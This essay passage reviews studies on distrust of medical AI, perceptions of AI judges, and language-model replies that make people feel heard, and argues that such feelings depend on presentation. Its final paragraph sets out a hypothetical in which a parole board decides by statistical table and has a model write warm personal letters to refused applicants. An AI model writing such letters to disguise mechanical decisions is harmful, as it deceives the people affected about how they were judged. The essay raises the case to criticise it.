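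Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge found in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that people resisted medical AI mainly because they expected a machine to neglect what was unique about them. In one study, they offered students a free stress assessment and said that the provider had been right in 82 to 85 percent of earlier cases. About 40 percent signed up when the provider was a doctor and 26 percent when it was a computer. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the machine's care as personalized or had the machine advise a doctor who made the decision.

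A hearing can reduce people's distrust of AI judges. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked people to rate legal proceedings before human and AI judges. With everything else equal, participants rated the proceedings before a human judge as fairer, mostly because they expected a more accurate and thorough decision. The gap shrank when the AI held a hearing and when people could understand its decision, and in some versions of the experiment it disappeared. In *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms*, published the same year, Gizem Yalcin and colleagues reported that people's trust in algorithmic judges was especially low in emotionally complex cases.

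Those experiments described imaginary judges. In *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak instead had people describe a difficult situation and receive a real reply. Replies from a language model made participants feel more heard than replies from other people, but participants felt less heard when told that a reply came from AI.

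Governments have good reason to care about these reactions. People who think a court is unfair may stop bringing it their disputes, and a prisoner who feels ignored may see no reason to cooperate with the parole board. The reactions also show that many people want something like individualized judgment, even if they would not call it that.

But these feelings can't settle whether someone is owed individualized judgment, because they depend so much on presentation. The students in Longoni's studies could not check whether the care was personalized, and the AI label in Yin's experiment changed how people felt about the same words. A parole board could exploit this by using a statistical table to decide whom to release and having a model write each applicant a warm personal letter. Pike might feel heard if hers mentioned her sister and her late husband, but the board would still have refused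 her because of what 68 strangers did.
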